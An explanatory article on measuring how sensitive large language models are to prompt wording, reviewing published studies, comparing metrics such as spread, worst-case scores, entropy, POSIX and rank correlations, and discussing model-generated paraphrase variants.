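# Measuring how sensitive a language model is to prompt wording, and using model-written prompt variants to do it

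## What prompt sensitivity is and why it matters for evaluation

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model to answer the same question differently when the wording or layout of its input, the prompt, changes. This matters to anyone who uses test results to compare models or to decide whether one is safe to release, because every score depends partly on the wording the tester happened to choose, and a single run doesn't show how much.

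*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) includes a small example. When asked "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?", Meta's model LLaMA 3.1 correctly answers "Khartoum". When "geographical location" replaces "city", the model answers "Sudan's confluence", which counts as wrong under the answer key. But the new question is broader, and "Sudan's confluence" is vague rather than false. A rewording that still asks for a city, such as "In which city do the Blue Nile and the White Nile join?", would make a fairer comparison. The example could show that the model failed to recall a fact when the wording changed, that the new wording changed the question's meaning, or that the answer key was too narrow.

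### A benchmark score is one draw from many

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. Each question is called an item, and the model being tested is the target model. The score is usually the share of items the target model gets right. Before giving an item to the model, the tester puts it in a template, which adds an instruction, labels for the answer options and perhaps a few solved examples. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) points out that benchmarks typically use one instruction template per task.

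A variant is any other wording or layout meant to ask the same thing. A template variant changes the instruction or layout that all items share, so it affects every item at once. Testers can also reword the items one by one. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of nearly all of 53,966 benchmark questions (it refused 31). With five paraphrases per item, a 1,000-item test has more possible versions than anyone could run, and the published score comes from one of them.

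A benchmark's original wording may not be typical of the ways its questions could be phrased. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy on the original questions with average accuracy over the originals and their paraphrases. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the average was lower for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 percentage points; GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%. If the original wording were typical, we would expect at least a few models to score higher with the paraphrases included. The models may have been trained on the original wording, or some paraphrases may have been faulty. Human checkers agreed in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset, that a pair of questions had exactly the same meaning, so a few bad paraphrases could account for part of a drop this small.

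A model's score can change even when the prompt's wording stays the same. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each next piece of text. At zero, the model always takes the most probable piece. Replicates, which are repeated runs of the same prompt with the same settings, tend to differ at higher temperatures, but they can also differ at zero. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites measurements in which the computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points of accuracy at temperature zero. So a tester who gets different answers to two wordings but has run no replicates can't be sure that the wording caused the difference.

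Some statistics are unavoidable from this point on. The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation that an estimate would show if someone repeated the whole study many times. A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it; if the standard error is right, about 95 of 100 such intervals contain the true value. For a benchmark mean, testers normally compute

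SE = s / √N,

where s is the standard deviation of the item scores and N the number of items. This formula treats the choice of items as the only source of chance. Suppose that wordings also differ, with variance σ², and that the study averages over V of them. Then, in the simplest case,

SE² = s²/N + σ²/V.

Adding test items reduces the error from sampling items but not the error from wording. In a hypothetical case, a model scores 80% under one wording, and the standard deviation between wordings is 2 points. With 1,000 items, the usual interval is ±2.5 points, and the interval that includes wording is ±4.6. With 10,000 items, they shrink to ±0.8 and ±4.0. If the wording effects follow a bell curve, the usual interval contains the model's average over wordings about 70% of the time with 1,000 items but only about 30% with 10,000, because it narrows around the score for a single wording.

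Messing found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. He replaced the voters with a judge, that is, a model that assesses the answers, and computed the usual interval from one judge with one prompt. Coverage was reasonable at 100 matches but had dropped to 78% at 2,000. (The choice of judge contributes to that gap as well as the wording, so it is not a pure measure of prompt sensitivity.)

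### Where the concern comes from

By 2021, Elazar and colleagues had reported that language models often answer paraphrased factual queries inconsistently. The problem became famous through a measurement in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* by Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), who changed only the format of the prompt: the separator after a label such as "Passage", capitalization, spacing and the numbering of options. Formatting is a good test of sensitivity because hardly anyone would argue that a colon changes a question's meaning.

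The study tested Meta's LLaMA-2 in three sizes, the open model Falcon-7B with and without training to follow instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The 53 tasks, all multiple-choice or classification, came from the Super-NaturalInstructions collection. In the main experiment, each prompt contained one or five solved examples, which stayed the same while the format changed. For each task, Sclar and colleagues drew ten plausible formats at random and computed the spread, the difference between the best and worst accuracy.

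The largest spread they highlight is 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The median spread was 7.5 points. In one task, the model sorts short passages into four kinds of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on this task from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the 4.3%; presumably the format pulled the model towards particular wrong labels. In a separate run with 320 formats, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

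The 76 points are an extreme case because they measure the gap between the best and worst formats on the task where that gap was largest. The median is smaller but still matters, since developers compete over differences of a point or two. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and classification with automatic marking is a small part of what people now do with language models. Later work disputes how far the result holds beyond that setting. Sclar and colleagues made the fairly restrained recommendation that people comparing models report a range of scores over plausible formats, and they accepted that one format may be enough for someone who is building a product and needs a prompt that works.

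### Unstable models or unstable measurements

There are two competing explanations for why a model's scores change when a prompt is reworded. One is that the model really is unstable, so a user who phrases a request differently gets a worse answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) leans this way and attributes up to half of the variance in a model's performance to changes that preserve the meaning of the prompt. The other is that the instability is mostly in the measurement. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much reported sensitivity comes from heuristic scoring, which uses fixed rules such as matching a text pattern or comparing the probabilities of the answer letters. These rules can mark a correct answer as wrong when its form is unexpected.

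How sensitive a model appears to prompt wording may depend partly on how its answers are scored. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues measured how often a single small edit, such as changing one separator, moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they checked whether the output began with the expected answer, 24% of edits had an effect that large. When they instead took the valid option to which the model gave the highest probability, 11% did. Some large effects therefore remained under the second scoring rule, and ranking options by probability is itself a heuristic.

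Messing gives a starker example from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, where the measured effect of wording depended on one template and how its replies were scored. Across four template variants, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and all the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the mean score. He excluded a fifth template, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. If he had kept it and scored the cut-off replies as wrong, the share due to wording would have been 70%.

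Average accuracy can stay nearly the same across prompt wordings while results on individual questions change, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. Faghih and colleagues screened their paraphrases for changed meaning and ran the models without random sampling. Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5%, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade across the wordings. Up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results.

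On the factual benchmarks, replies were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted, so those percentages also count changes between "incorrect" and "not attempted". GPT-3.5's results on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, show how much this can matter. It was correct on 9.1% of the original questions, and "correct" was the most common grade for 6.8%. Even if those two groups did not overlap, only 15.9% of questions could have moved into or out of "correct", but the reported mismatch is 21.8%. At least a quarter of the mismatches must therefore be between wrong answers and declined ones. These changes are still instability, and a user might well care about them, but they are not cases where the model knows a fact under one wording and not under another.

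The figures also differ partly because they measure different quantities. The 2.7% is a share of the variance of a benchmark mean, while the "half" in *Brittlebench* is a share of the variance in whether individual answers are correct, so both could be right about the same model.

### What goes wrong when the answer is wrong

The most obvious problem with prompt sensitivity is that it can change how models rank. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B under different prompt formats. When one model led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under a different format with probability 0.141. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 samples, so two testers using different formats could each have published a clear winner and disagreed about which model it was. Rankings don't always change this much. Faghih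 and colleagues report that *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* found that paraphrasing prompts lowered accuracy significantly but left the leaderboard order largely intact.

The right response to a flipped ranking depends on its cause. If the scoring rule rejects one model's correct answers because of their phrasing, the tester should fix the rule, and blaming the model is unfair to its developer. If the models really do respond differently, a better rule won't help, and the ranking holds only for users who write like the benchmark. Developers can also exploit noise in the scores. Messing cites a report that 27 private versions of Llama 4 went through Chatbot Arena before launch and that only the best result became public. Picking the best of 27 random draws would be expected to raise the score by roughly two standard deviations of the test's noise.

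Safety tests have the same weakness, but wording may not be the main source of it. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, checks whether a model's responses are unsafe in categories such as self-harm and violent crime. Messing had three judge models rate 141 responses under several wordings of the judge's instructions. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and wording for less than 0.5%, so a team would gain little by rewording those instructions. Messing held the target models' responses fixed, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in one phrasing would comply with it in another.

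Prompt sensitivity has its widest consequences in research that uses language models as annotators. Social scientists increasingly have a model label thousands of texts, for instance by political position, and then run a regression on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 such labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and several prompts. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos, and compared each conclusion with the one supported by the reference labels. The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and small models for about half. The most common error was missing a real effect. The risk varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some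 attempts to classify ideology.

Just by choosing among the tested models and prompts, a researcher could deliberately produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, and a significant effect in the wrong direction for 68.3% of those with a true effect. But in Baumann and colleagues' regression of what predicts a wrong conclusion across all combinations, prompt-engineering choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. Task characteristics accounted for 21%, and the model's accuracy as an annotator for 8%.

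These findings are compatible. Someone who hunts for a convenient result needs only one odd combination of model and prompt, and with enough combinations one usually turns up. The regression measures the effect of changing the prompt across all combinations, which is small. The 68.3% comes from choosing freely among models as well as wordings, so it is a poor estimate of what rewording alone can do. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their choice of model and prompt in advance and report every combination they tested.

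## Choosing what to measure

"Prompt sensitivity" is used for at least half a dozen quantities, including the risk from someone searching for a prompt that gives a convenient result and the effect of a typical change of prompt. A model can score zero on one and the maximum on another. So before writing any variants, a tester has to decide which wordings the result should hold for, and whether the study is about average scores, answers to single items or the ranking of several models.

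### Which wordings the result should hold for

The easiest case is a fixed list of prompts. A company whose product uses five templates wants to know how the model does on those five. Once it has tested them all, wording adds no sampling error, though the choice of test items still does.

More often, the tester wants to draw conclusions about all reasonable paraphrases, and the variants are only a sample of them. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, describe the full set as a probability distribution over all prompts that mean the same as a reference prompt. Because this distribution is unknown, they approximate it with 30 wordings, the original plus others that language models wrote, and acknowledge that such a sample may be biased.

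If a tester instead cares about what real users type, common phrasings should count for more than rare ones. Suppose a model scores 90% on a phrasing that 95% of users choose and 50% on one that the other 5% choose. The average score across users is 88%, but the unweighted average of the two phrasings is 70%. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, note that real requests often don't divide into an instruction and an input, so they reworded whole requests instead of a shared template. However, GPT-4 wrote their paraphrases and people then revised them for fluency, whereas real users also send typos and half-sentences.

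The kind of prompt change measured can matter more than the choice of model. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2024) compared spelling errors, paraphrases and new templates using a single sensitivity index, explained below in the part on answer probabilities. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B scored 0.08 for spelling errors, 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for templates. On open-ended requests, it scored higher for paraphrases (0.25) than for templates (0.20). A paper could report any of these values as the model's prompt sensitivity.

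### Two models that always score 50%

Suppose that a test has four items and four variants, and that two models get these items right:

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Model B | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 1 |
| Accuracy of each model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model A's result on each item is the same under every variant. Model B gets every item right under two variants and wrong under the other two. All four items are yes/no questions, so each has only one possible wrong answer, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

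### Spread and standard deviation

Write a_v for a model's accuracy under variant v, V for the number of variants and ā for the average of the accuracies. Then

spread = max a_v − min a_v,

standard deviation = √( Σ (a_v − ā)² / (V − 1) ).

If the variants are a complete list rather than a sample, the divisor is V. Both measures are zero for Model A. They are also zero for Model B, because its gains and losses cancel exactly.

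Spread is easy to explain, and it's the right measure for someone who wants to know how far apart two honest testers' results could be. But it depends on only the best and worst results, and it tends to grow with the number of variants. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected spread is 1.1 standard deviations with two variants, 3.1 with ten and about 5 with 100. Under the same assumption, Sclar and colleagues' median spreads of 7.5 points over ten formats and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo over 320 formats correspond to standard deviations of roughly 2.4 and 1.1 points, so the two results differ more than their spreads suggest.

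The standard deviation uses every variant and doesn't grow systematically as the tester adds more. It also estimates σ, the quantity that goes into the error of a benchmark mean, but tends to overestimate it because replicate noise also affects the scores. Measuring the share of all variation that comes from wording, as in *Brittlebench*, requires separating the sources of variation first.

Knowing how standard deviation and spread relate helps in checking published figures. Hua and colleagues report that, when a model judged the answers, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a standard deviation of 0.005 and a spread of 0.17 over 12 templates. These can't both be right, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can differ by at most about 0.025, though a spread of 0.017 would be possible.

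### Summary scores for different users

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that no single summary of a model's scores suits everyone. Their evidence comes from 39 tasks. Ten are from LMentry, a benchmark of small language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and 29 are from BIG-bench Hard and BIG-bench Lite, two subsets of BIG-bench.

For LMentry and BIG-bench Hard, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote about 5,000 template variants. It either rephrased the original template or first described the task and then wrote new templates from the description. A member of the team checked them all and accepted 90% for LMentry and 84% for BIG-bench Hard. For BIG-bench Lite, the team used 7 to 12 templates per task that people had written for another study. The main experiment tested 16 open models (11 of them on BIG-bench Hard) with 100 items per template, and a smaller experiment tested four OpenAI models.

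The paper reports 6.5 million combinations of model, template and item. That total seems to include the rejected templates, because the combinations that use accepted templates on LMentry and BIG-bench Hard come to about 5.9 million.

Mizrahi and colleagues propose three scores:

maximum = max a_v,

average = ā,

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average)).

"State of What Art? A Call for Multi-Prompt LLM Evaluation" recommends the maximum score across prompt templates for a developer building one product, who can pick the best template and keep it. It recommends the average for a company releasing a general-purpose model, since other people will write the prompts. For choosing a model to serve many applications, it suggests a score that combines peak ability and stability, because both matter there.

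A model's maximum and average scores can differ widely. On an LMentry task about rhyming words, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-13B tied for first place on the maximum, at 74%, but their averages were 17% and 15%. Their combined scores were 0.32 and 0.30, so a model that scored 50% under every template would beat both on this measure. The benchmarks' original templates were also a poor guide to both scores. On 7 of the 10 LMentry tasks, the original template put Alpaca-13B more than one standard deviation above its average. For most tasks in the whole study, the top three models under the original template were not the top three by maximum or by average.

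The case for matching the score to the user is convincing, but chance can inflate the maximum score across templates. With 100 items, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If 200 templates all had a true accuracy of 50% and the tester drew new items for each, the best of them would still be expected to score about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise developers to confirm the winning template on new items.

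The combined score can also hide the trade-off it is meant to capture. A model with a maximum of 90% and an average of 50% gets 0.54, and so does a model with a maximum of 60% and an average of 50%. Anyone who publishes the combined score should also publish the maximum and the average.

Some of the low averages may also have causes other than misunderstanding. Models built on Meta's LLaMA scored below 5% on many LMentry templates. That is surprisingly low for such simple exercises, and could mean that the scoring script didn't recognise the form of their answers.

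The average also takes less compute to estimate than the maximum. For the OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average by giving each item one randomly chosen template and repeating this 20 times. To estimate the maximum, they had to eliminate templates in rounds, testing all of them on 10 items, the best 100 on another 10, and the best 10 on the rest.

None of these summaries distinguishes the two models in the example, because both models have a maximum and an average of 50% and a combined score of 0.5.

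### Whether single answers change

Item consistency does separate them. The strictest version is the share of items on which a model gets the same result under every variant, which is 100% for Model A and 0% for Model B. A gentler version takes every pair of variants and asks how often the two results agree. For an item that a model gets right under k of V variants,

pairwise agreement = ( k(k − 1) + (V − k)(V − k − 1) ) / ( V(V − 1) ).

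Model A's agreement is 1 on every item. Model B has k = 2 and V = 4, which gives 4/12, or one third.

Real models can look much like Model B. To check their judge, Hua and colleagues had people grade Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. Overall, correctness was the same under every template for 73% of questions, and they concluded that templates have minimal impact. But correctness changed at least once on 24 of the 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also changed on 7 of the 50 from ARC-Challenge, even though the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy on that benchmark was only about half a point.

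The strict version has the same weakness as spread, because every added variant is another chance for a result to change. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of getting an item right under any given wording. Its results agree across two wordings 90.5% of the time, but across 12 wordings only 54% of the time. Expected pairwise agreement stays at 90.5% however many wordings there are, so it is better for comparing studies that use different numbers of wordings. Neither version measures quality, since a model that gets every item wrong under every wording would score 100% on both.

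Plotting the number of variants under which a model gets each item right is also useful. For Model A the counts are 4, 4, 0 and 0, and for Model B they are all 2. Razavi and colleagues plotted these counts for questions with ten wordings each. When the model got the original wording right, it tended to get many of the others right, and when it got the original wrong, it tended to get few. But many questions fell in between, which an average would hide.

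Comparing only whether answers are correct misses changes from one wrong answer to another. If the items had four options instead of two, Model A could pick a different wrong option for item 3 almost every time without changing the numbers above. A study of how users experience a model should therefore compare the answers themselves.

It is hard to decide whether two free-text answers are the same, and automatic similarity scores are a risky way to do it. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) gives the example of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One rewording of the prompt left the diagnosis correct but changed the labels in the structured reply. Another led to a wrong diagnosis, fluid in the lungs. BERTScore, a common measure of text similarity, gave the first reply 0.75 and the second 0.67. This is a single case, but the scores differed by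 only 0.08 when one reply had a formatting slip and the other a wrong diagnosis.

### The worst wording of each request

An average is little comfort to a user whose phrasing happens to be the bad one. For this reason Cao and colleagues report a worst-case score. If s_iv is the score on item i under variant v, and there are N items,

worst = (1/N) Σ_i min_v s_iv.

To compute the worst-case score, we take each item's minimum score across prompt variants, then average over items. In the example, Model A's worst-case score is 50% and Model B's is 0%. If we take the maximum instead, their best-case scores are 50% and 100%.

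Cao and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. A judge model compared each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo and estimated the probability that the tested model's reply was better. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29.2%, with a worst case of 9.4% and a best case of 54.9%. Any one set of prompts is unlikely to score at either extreme, because a user would get 9.4% only by choosing the worst of the 11 wordings for every request.

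The extremes also depend heavily on the number of wordings. The gap between best and worst averaged 16.3 points with two wordings, 24.5 with three, 33.6 with five and 45.5 with all 11, while the average score stayed at 29.2%. Random draws from a bell curve would produce almost exactly this growth. Going from two draws to 11 should multiply the expected gap by 2.81, and here it grew by a factor of 2.79. The 45.5-point gap is therefore about as informative as the gap for two wordings would be. A study with 30 paraphrases would very likely find a larger gap for the same model, although Cao and colleagues say that the values level off and that ten paraphrases are enough.

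One faulty paraphrase can also ruin a worst-case score. Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing incorrect templates hardly changed model rankings on their summary scores, and they suggest that manual checking may be unnecessary. Skipping the check is reasonable for an average over about 200 templates. But if 10% of paraphrases are faulty and each item has ten, about 65% of items have at least one faulty paraphrase, and that paraphrase may well produce the item's lowest score. Cao and colleagues had people review every paraphrase, which a worst-case score needs.

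The wordings that work worst differ between models, so testers can't find them once and reuse them. Cao and colleagues tested seven models and found almost no paraphrase that was the worst for all of them. Within the Llama family, the models shared a worst paraphrase on 2% of requests. The Llama models and ChatGPT also did little better than chance when asked which of two wordings would get a better reply from them.

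### Measures that need no answer key

Errica and colleagues designed two measures for classification tasks, where the model picks one of C classes. They first average the model's predictions for an item over all wordings, which gives a probability p(c) for each class c. The item's sensitivity is the entropy of these probabilities, a standard measure of how evenly they are spread, on a scale from 0 to 1:

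sensitivity = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c) / ln C.

Model A gives the same answer to an item under every prompt variant, so its sensitivity is 0. Model B answers "yes" under two variants and "no" under the other two, so its sensitivity is 1, the maximum.

Because the formula doesn't involve the correct answer, developers can use it on unlabelled data to find the inputs on which a model is most sensitive to wording. Errica and colleagues did this with TREC, a task in which a model sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for. The ten items on which Llama 3 was most sensitive all asked for a date, such as "When was the telephone invented?" The prompt hadn't explained that dates belong to the class "Number". Once they added a sentence saying so, most of the instability disappeared, and the model's correct answers to those ten items rose from 152 to 259 out of 300.

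The measure isolates prompt sensitivity only if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If a model answers "yes" half the time whatever the wording, its averaged probabilities are one half each, so its sensitivity is 1, although wording has no effect. The entropy of the averaged probabilities equals the average entropy within each wording plus a part that comes from differences between wordings, and only the second part is prompt sensitivity. Errica and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes the first part close to zero. Anyone who samples at a higher temperature has to subtract the first part.

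Their other measure, consistency, compares two items that belong to the same true class:

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ_c |p(c) − q(c)|,

where p and q are the averaged probabilities for the two items. They average this over all pairs in the class, so it does need an answer key. A high value suggests that rewording causes similar mistakes throughout the class, and that a better prompt might fix many of them at once.

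Errica and colleagues' measure of consistency is easy to misread. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for items 1 and 2 and "no" for items 3 and 4. Model A and Model B then both have a consistency of 1, even though Model B is split evenly on every item. If "yes" is instead correct for items 1 and 3, Model A's consistency drops to 0.5 and Model B's stays at 1, so the unstable model looks more consistent than the stable one. Errica and colleagues note that a random guesser also scores close to 1. Consistency is only useful alongside sensitivity and accuracy.

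### Answer probabilities

A model can give the same answer under two wordings of a prompt but assign it a much lower probability under one of them. Chatterjee and colleagues built POSIX (prompt sensitivity index) to capture this difference. They also argue that accuracy doesn't distinguish a model that always makes the same mistake from one that makes a new mistake each time.

To compute it, the tester collects the model's reply y_v to each wording x_v. The next step is to work out how probable that same reply would have been under each of the other wordings. For one item,

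ψ = 1/(V(V − 1)) × Σ_u Σ_v (1/L_v) | log( P(y_v | x_u) / P(y_v | x_v) ) |,

where L_v is the length of the reply in tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. POSIX is the average of ψ over items. With natural logarithms, Llama-2-7B's 1.12 for templates on MMLU means that swapping one template for another typically changed the probability of a reply by a factor of about three per token.

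POSIX uses the probabilities of replies, which we can't get from right and wrong results alone, so we assume that every reply is one token long and that each model gives its chosen answer a probability of 90%. Model A's ψ is then 0. For Model B, 8 of the 12 ordered pairs of variants involve different answers, and each contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, so ψ = 1.46. If Model B gave its chosen answers a probability of only 60%, its ψ would be 0.27, even though its answers would change in the same way. Model A's ψ would also be 0.27 if it gave its answer a probability of 90% under two variants and 60% under the other two, though its answer never changes.

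POSIX therefore mixes how often answers change with how confident the model is, which makes some of Chatterjee and colleagues' comparisons hard to interpret. For paraphrased open-ended requests, the chat version of Llama-2-7B had a value of 0.66 and the base version 0.25. The chat version's answers may change more, or it may just concentrate its probability on fewer replies, which would raise the value even if users saw no more variation. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that two replies can produce a high value even when they differ only in wording.

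The amount of computation is another obstacle. With 21 wordings, each item needs 420 comparisons, so the roughly 14,000 questions of MMLU need nearly 6 million. The tester must also be able to get the model's probability for a reply that came from a different prompt, which many commercial services don't offer. The study used only open models.

### Rankings

For someone who only wants to know which model is best, it doesn't matter if every score falls by five points under a new template. The question is whether the order changes. Hua and colleagues rank the K models under each template and compute Spearman's correlation for each pair of templates:

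ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_k d_k² / (K(K² − 1)),

where d_k is the difference between model k's ranks under the two templates. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. They then average over all pairs of templates. Models A and B tie under every variant, so for them there is no ranking to correlate.

Mizrahi and colleagues use Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. When there are no ties, the mean Spearman correlation equals (VW − 1)/(V − 1), where V is the number of templates, so the two measures are nearly equal with 150 or more templates. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.87 across the 25 tasks from LMentry and BIG-bench Hard. The low values arise partly because the same edit can help one model and hurt another. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in LMentry templates lowered the accuracy of Google's Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised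 that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

Mizrahi and colleagues also found, for 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is less alarming than it sounds because a typical task has more than 10,000 pairs of templates, so the worst pair is an extreme case, just as a spread is.

A mean correlation depends on which models are in the comparison. If two neighbours swap places, Spearman's correlation falls to 0.80 in a list of four but only to 0.96 in a list of seven. Adding models that are clearly better or worse than the rest raises the correlation further, because no rewording changes their rank. On GPQA Diamond, with a model as judge, Hua and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.90 for seven models. For the four open models alone it was 0.50, which is the relevant figure for a buyer choosing among those four.

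### Matching the measure to the purpose

The values for POSIX below assume the probabilities given above, and those for Errica and colleagues' consistency cover both ways of labelling the items.

| What the tester wants to know | Measure | Model A | Model B | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart published scores could be | Spread | 0 | 0 | Misses changes that cancel across items; tends to grow as variants are added |
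| How much error wording adds to a benchmark mean | Standard deviation across variants | 0 | 0 | Misses changes that cancel; includes replicate noise |
| How well a product with one chosen template could do | Maximum | 50% | 50% | Rises with the number of templates tried; needs a check on new items |
| How well a model does for people who write their own prompts | Average | 50% | 50% | Hides templates that fail badly; ignores how common each wording is unless weighted |
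| Which model suits many applications | Combined score | 0.5 | 0.5 | Gives equal scores to stable and unstable models |
| Whether rephrasing changes a result | Item consistency (pairwise) | 1 | 0.33 | High for a model that is always wrong; misses changes between wrong answers if it compares only correctness |
| How bad the result could be for an unlucky user | Worst-case score per item | 50% | 0% | Falls as variants are added; one faulty variant can set it |
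| Which items are unstable, without an answer key | Errica and colleagues' sensitivity | 0 | 1 | Counts random sampling as sensitivity at higher temperatures |
| Whether a whole class suffers from the same mistakes | Errica and colleagues' consistency | 0.5 or 1 | 1 | High for a random guesser |
| Whether the model's confidence shifts | POSIX | 0 or 0.27 | 0.27 or 1.46 | Mixes confidence with changes of answer; needs answer probabilities |
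| Whether a leaderboard would keep its order | Mean Spearman correlation | none (tie) | none (tie) | Depends on which models take part; ignores the size of the gaps between them |

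## Producing variants and checking that they ask the same question

Every measure of prompt sensitivity depends on the variants asking the same question. If a variant changes the question, a model that answers the new question correctly will look unstable, and no formula can detect this afterwards. A variant must therefore have the same correct answer as the original and keep the information needed to reach it, a property called semantic preservation. Tone, grammar and spelling may change.

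### Variants from people and from rules

Writing variants by hand works well for templates, because all items share the same templates and a dozen good wordings might take an afternoon. Rewording the items themselves takes far longer. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* needed about 265,000 paraphrases of benchmark questions. At one minute each, writing them by hand would take one person about 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Hand-written variants also tend to come from a few researchers, who may phrase things similarly.

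Changing text by fixed rules takes almost no compute, and anyone can repeat it exactly. Romanou and colleagues use a program that adds typos, deletes common words such as "of", splits and merges words, inserts extra spaces, and puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. The tester can also set how heavily the text is changed. By default, the program gives each word a 50% chance of a typo. Few people make that many typos, so results at this setting show how a model handles garbled text more than how it handles ordinary careless typing.

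Reordering the answer options is another rule-based change. Messing cites a finding that small changes of this kind moved models by up to eight places on an MMLU leaderboard. But rules apply regardless of a question's meaning. Shuffling the options ruins a question whose last option is "all of the above", and a typo in an equation can change the answer, so Romanou and colleagues' program doesn't alter equations.

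### Letting a model paraphrase freely

Many studies have a language model, the generator, write the variants. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* follows a typical procedure, using GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question. The questions were multiple-choice and came from six benchmarks. (The paper gives a total of 53,966 questions, but its counts for the six benchmarks add up to 52,966, so the total appears to be an error.) The generator had to preserve the meaning, avoid negations, keep questions as questions and complete any sentence fragments. The answer options and their order stayed the same. The 34 target models, including GPT-4o mini itself, answered every wording of each question by giving the number of an option.

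The average model gave more than one answer to 15 to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark, across the original wording and five paraphrases. It gave all four possible answers to fewer than 1%. These averages probably understate how much most of the models varied, because six of the 34 may have picked the same option number every time. Those six have almost identical accuracies on each benchmark, all between 22 and 27%, which is what we would see if they did. If so, the other 28 changed their answer on roughly 18 to 36% of questions.

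It is hard to tell how many of these changes come from faulty paraphrases, because the study checked validity indirectly. The researchers added the paraphrases one at a time and found that the number of different answers rose steadily. They took this as evidence that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, since faulty ones might have produced an erratic or reversed pattern. But adding a paraphrase can't lower the number of different answers, even if it asks a different question. They also found that average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. That suggests the generator's last paraphrase was no worse than its first, but both could be equally faulty.

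Even a low fault rate would matter here, as it does for worst-case scores. If 5% of paraphrases were faulty at random, 23% of questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase, which is in the middle of the reported range. If 1% were faulty, 5% of questions would have one or more. The researchers acknowledge that the paraphrases need further validation and plan to check some by hand.

The instructions to the generator may have caused some faults. Each item in HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, describes the start of a scene, and the target model picks the sentence that comes next. If the generator completes a fragment in one of these items, it could give away the answer or rule it out. The ban on negations is awkward for questions like "Which of these is not a mammal?"

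Models also refuse to rewrite some items. GPT-4o mini refused only a few, typically because of explicit language. Such refusals hardly matter for school science questions, but in a safety benchmark the refused items could be the most important ones.

### Paraphrasing under a rule

When the generator paraphrases freely, the tester doesn't know which kinds of rewording it produced. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, sorted a set of free paraphrases by type and found mostly synonyms and more formal language, with very few changes of preposition. Their sorting method produced many false positives, so the exact mix is uncertain. Their framework, AUGMENT, instead prompts the generator for one specific kind of change at a time.

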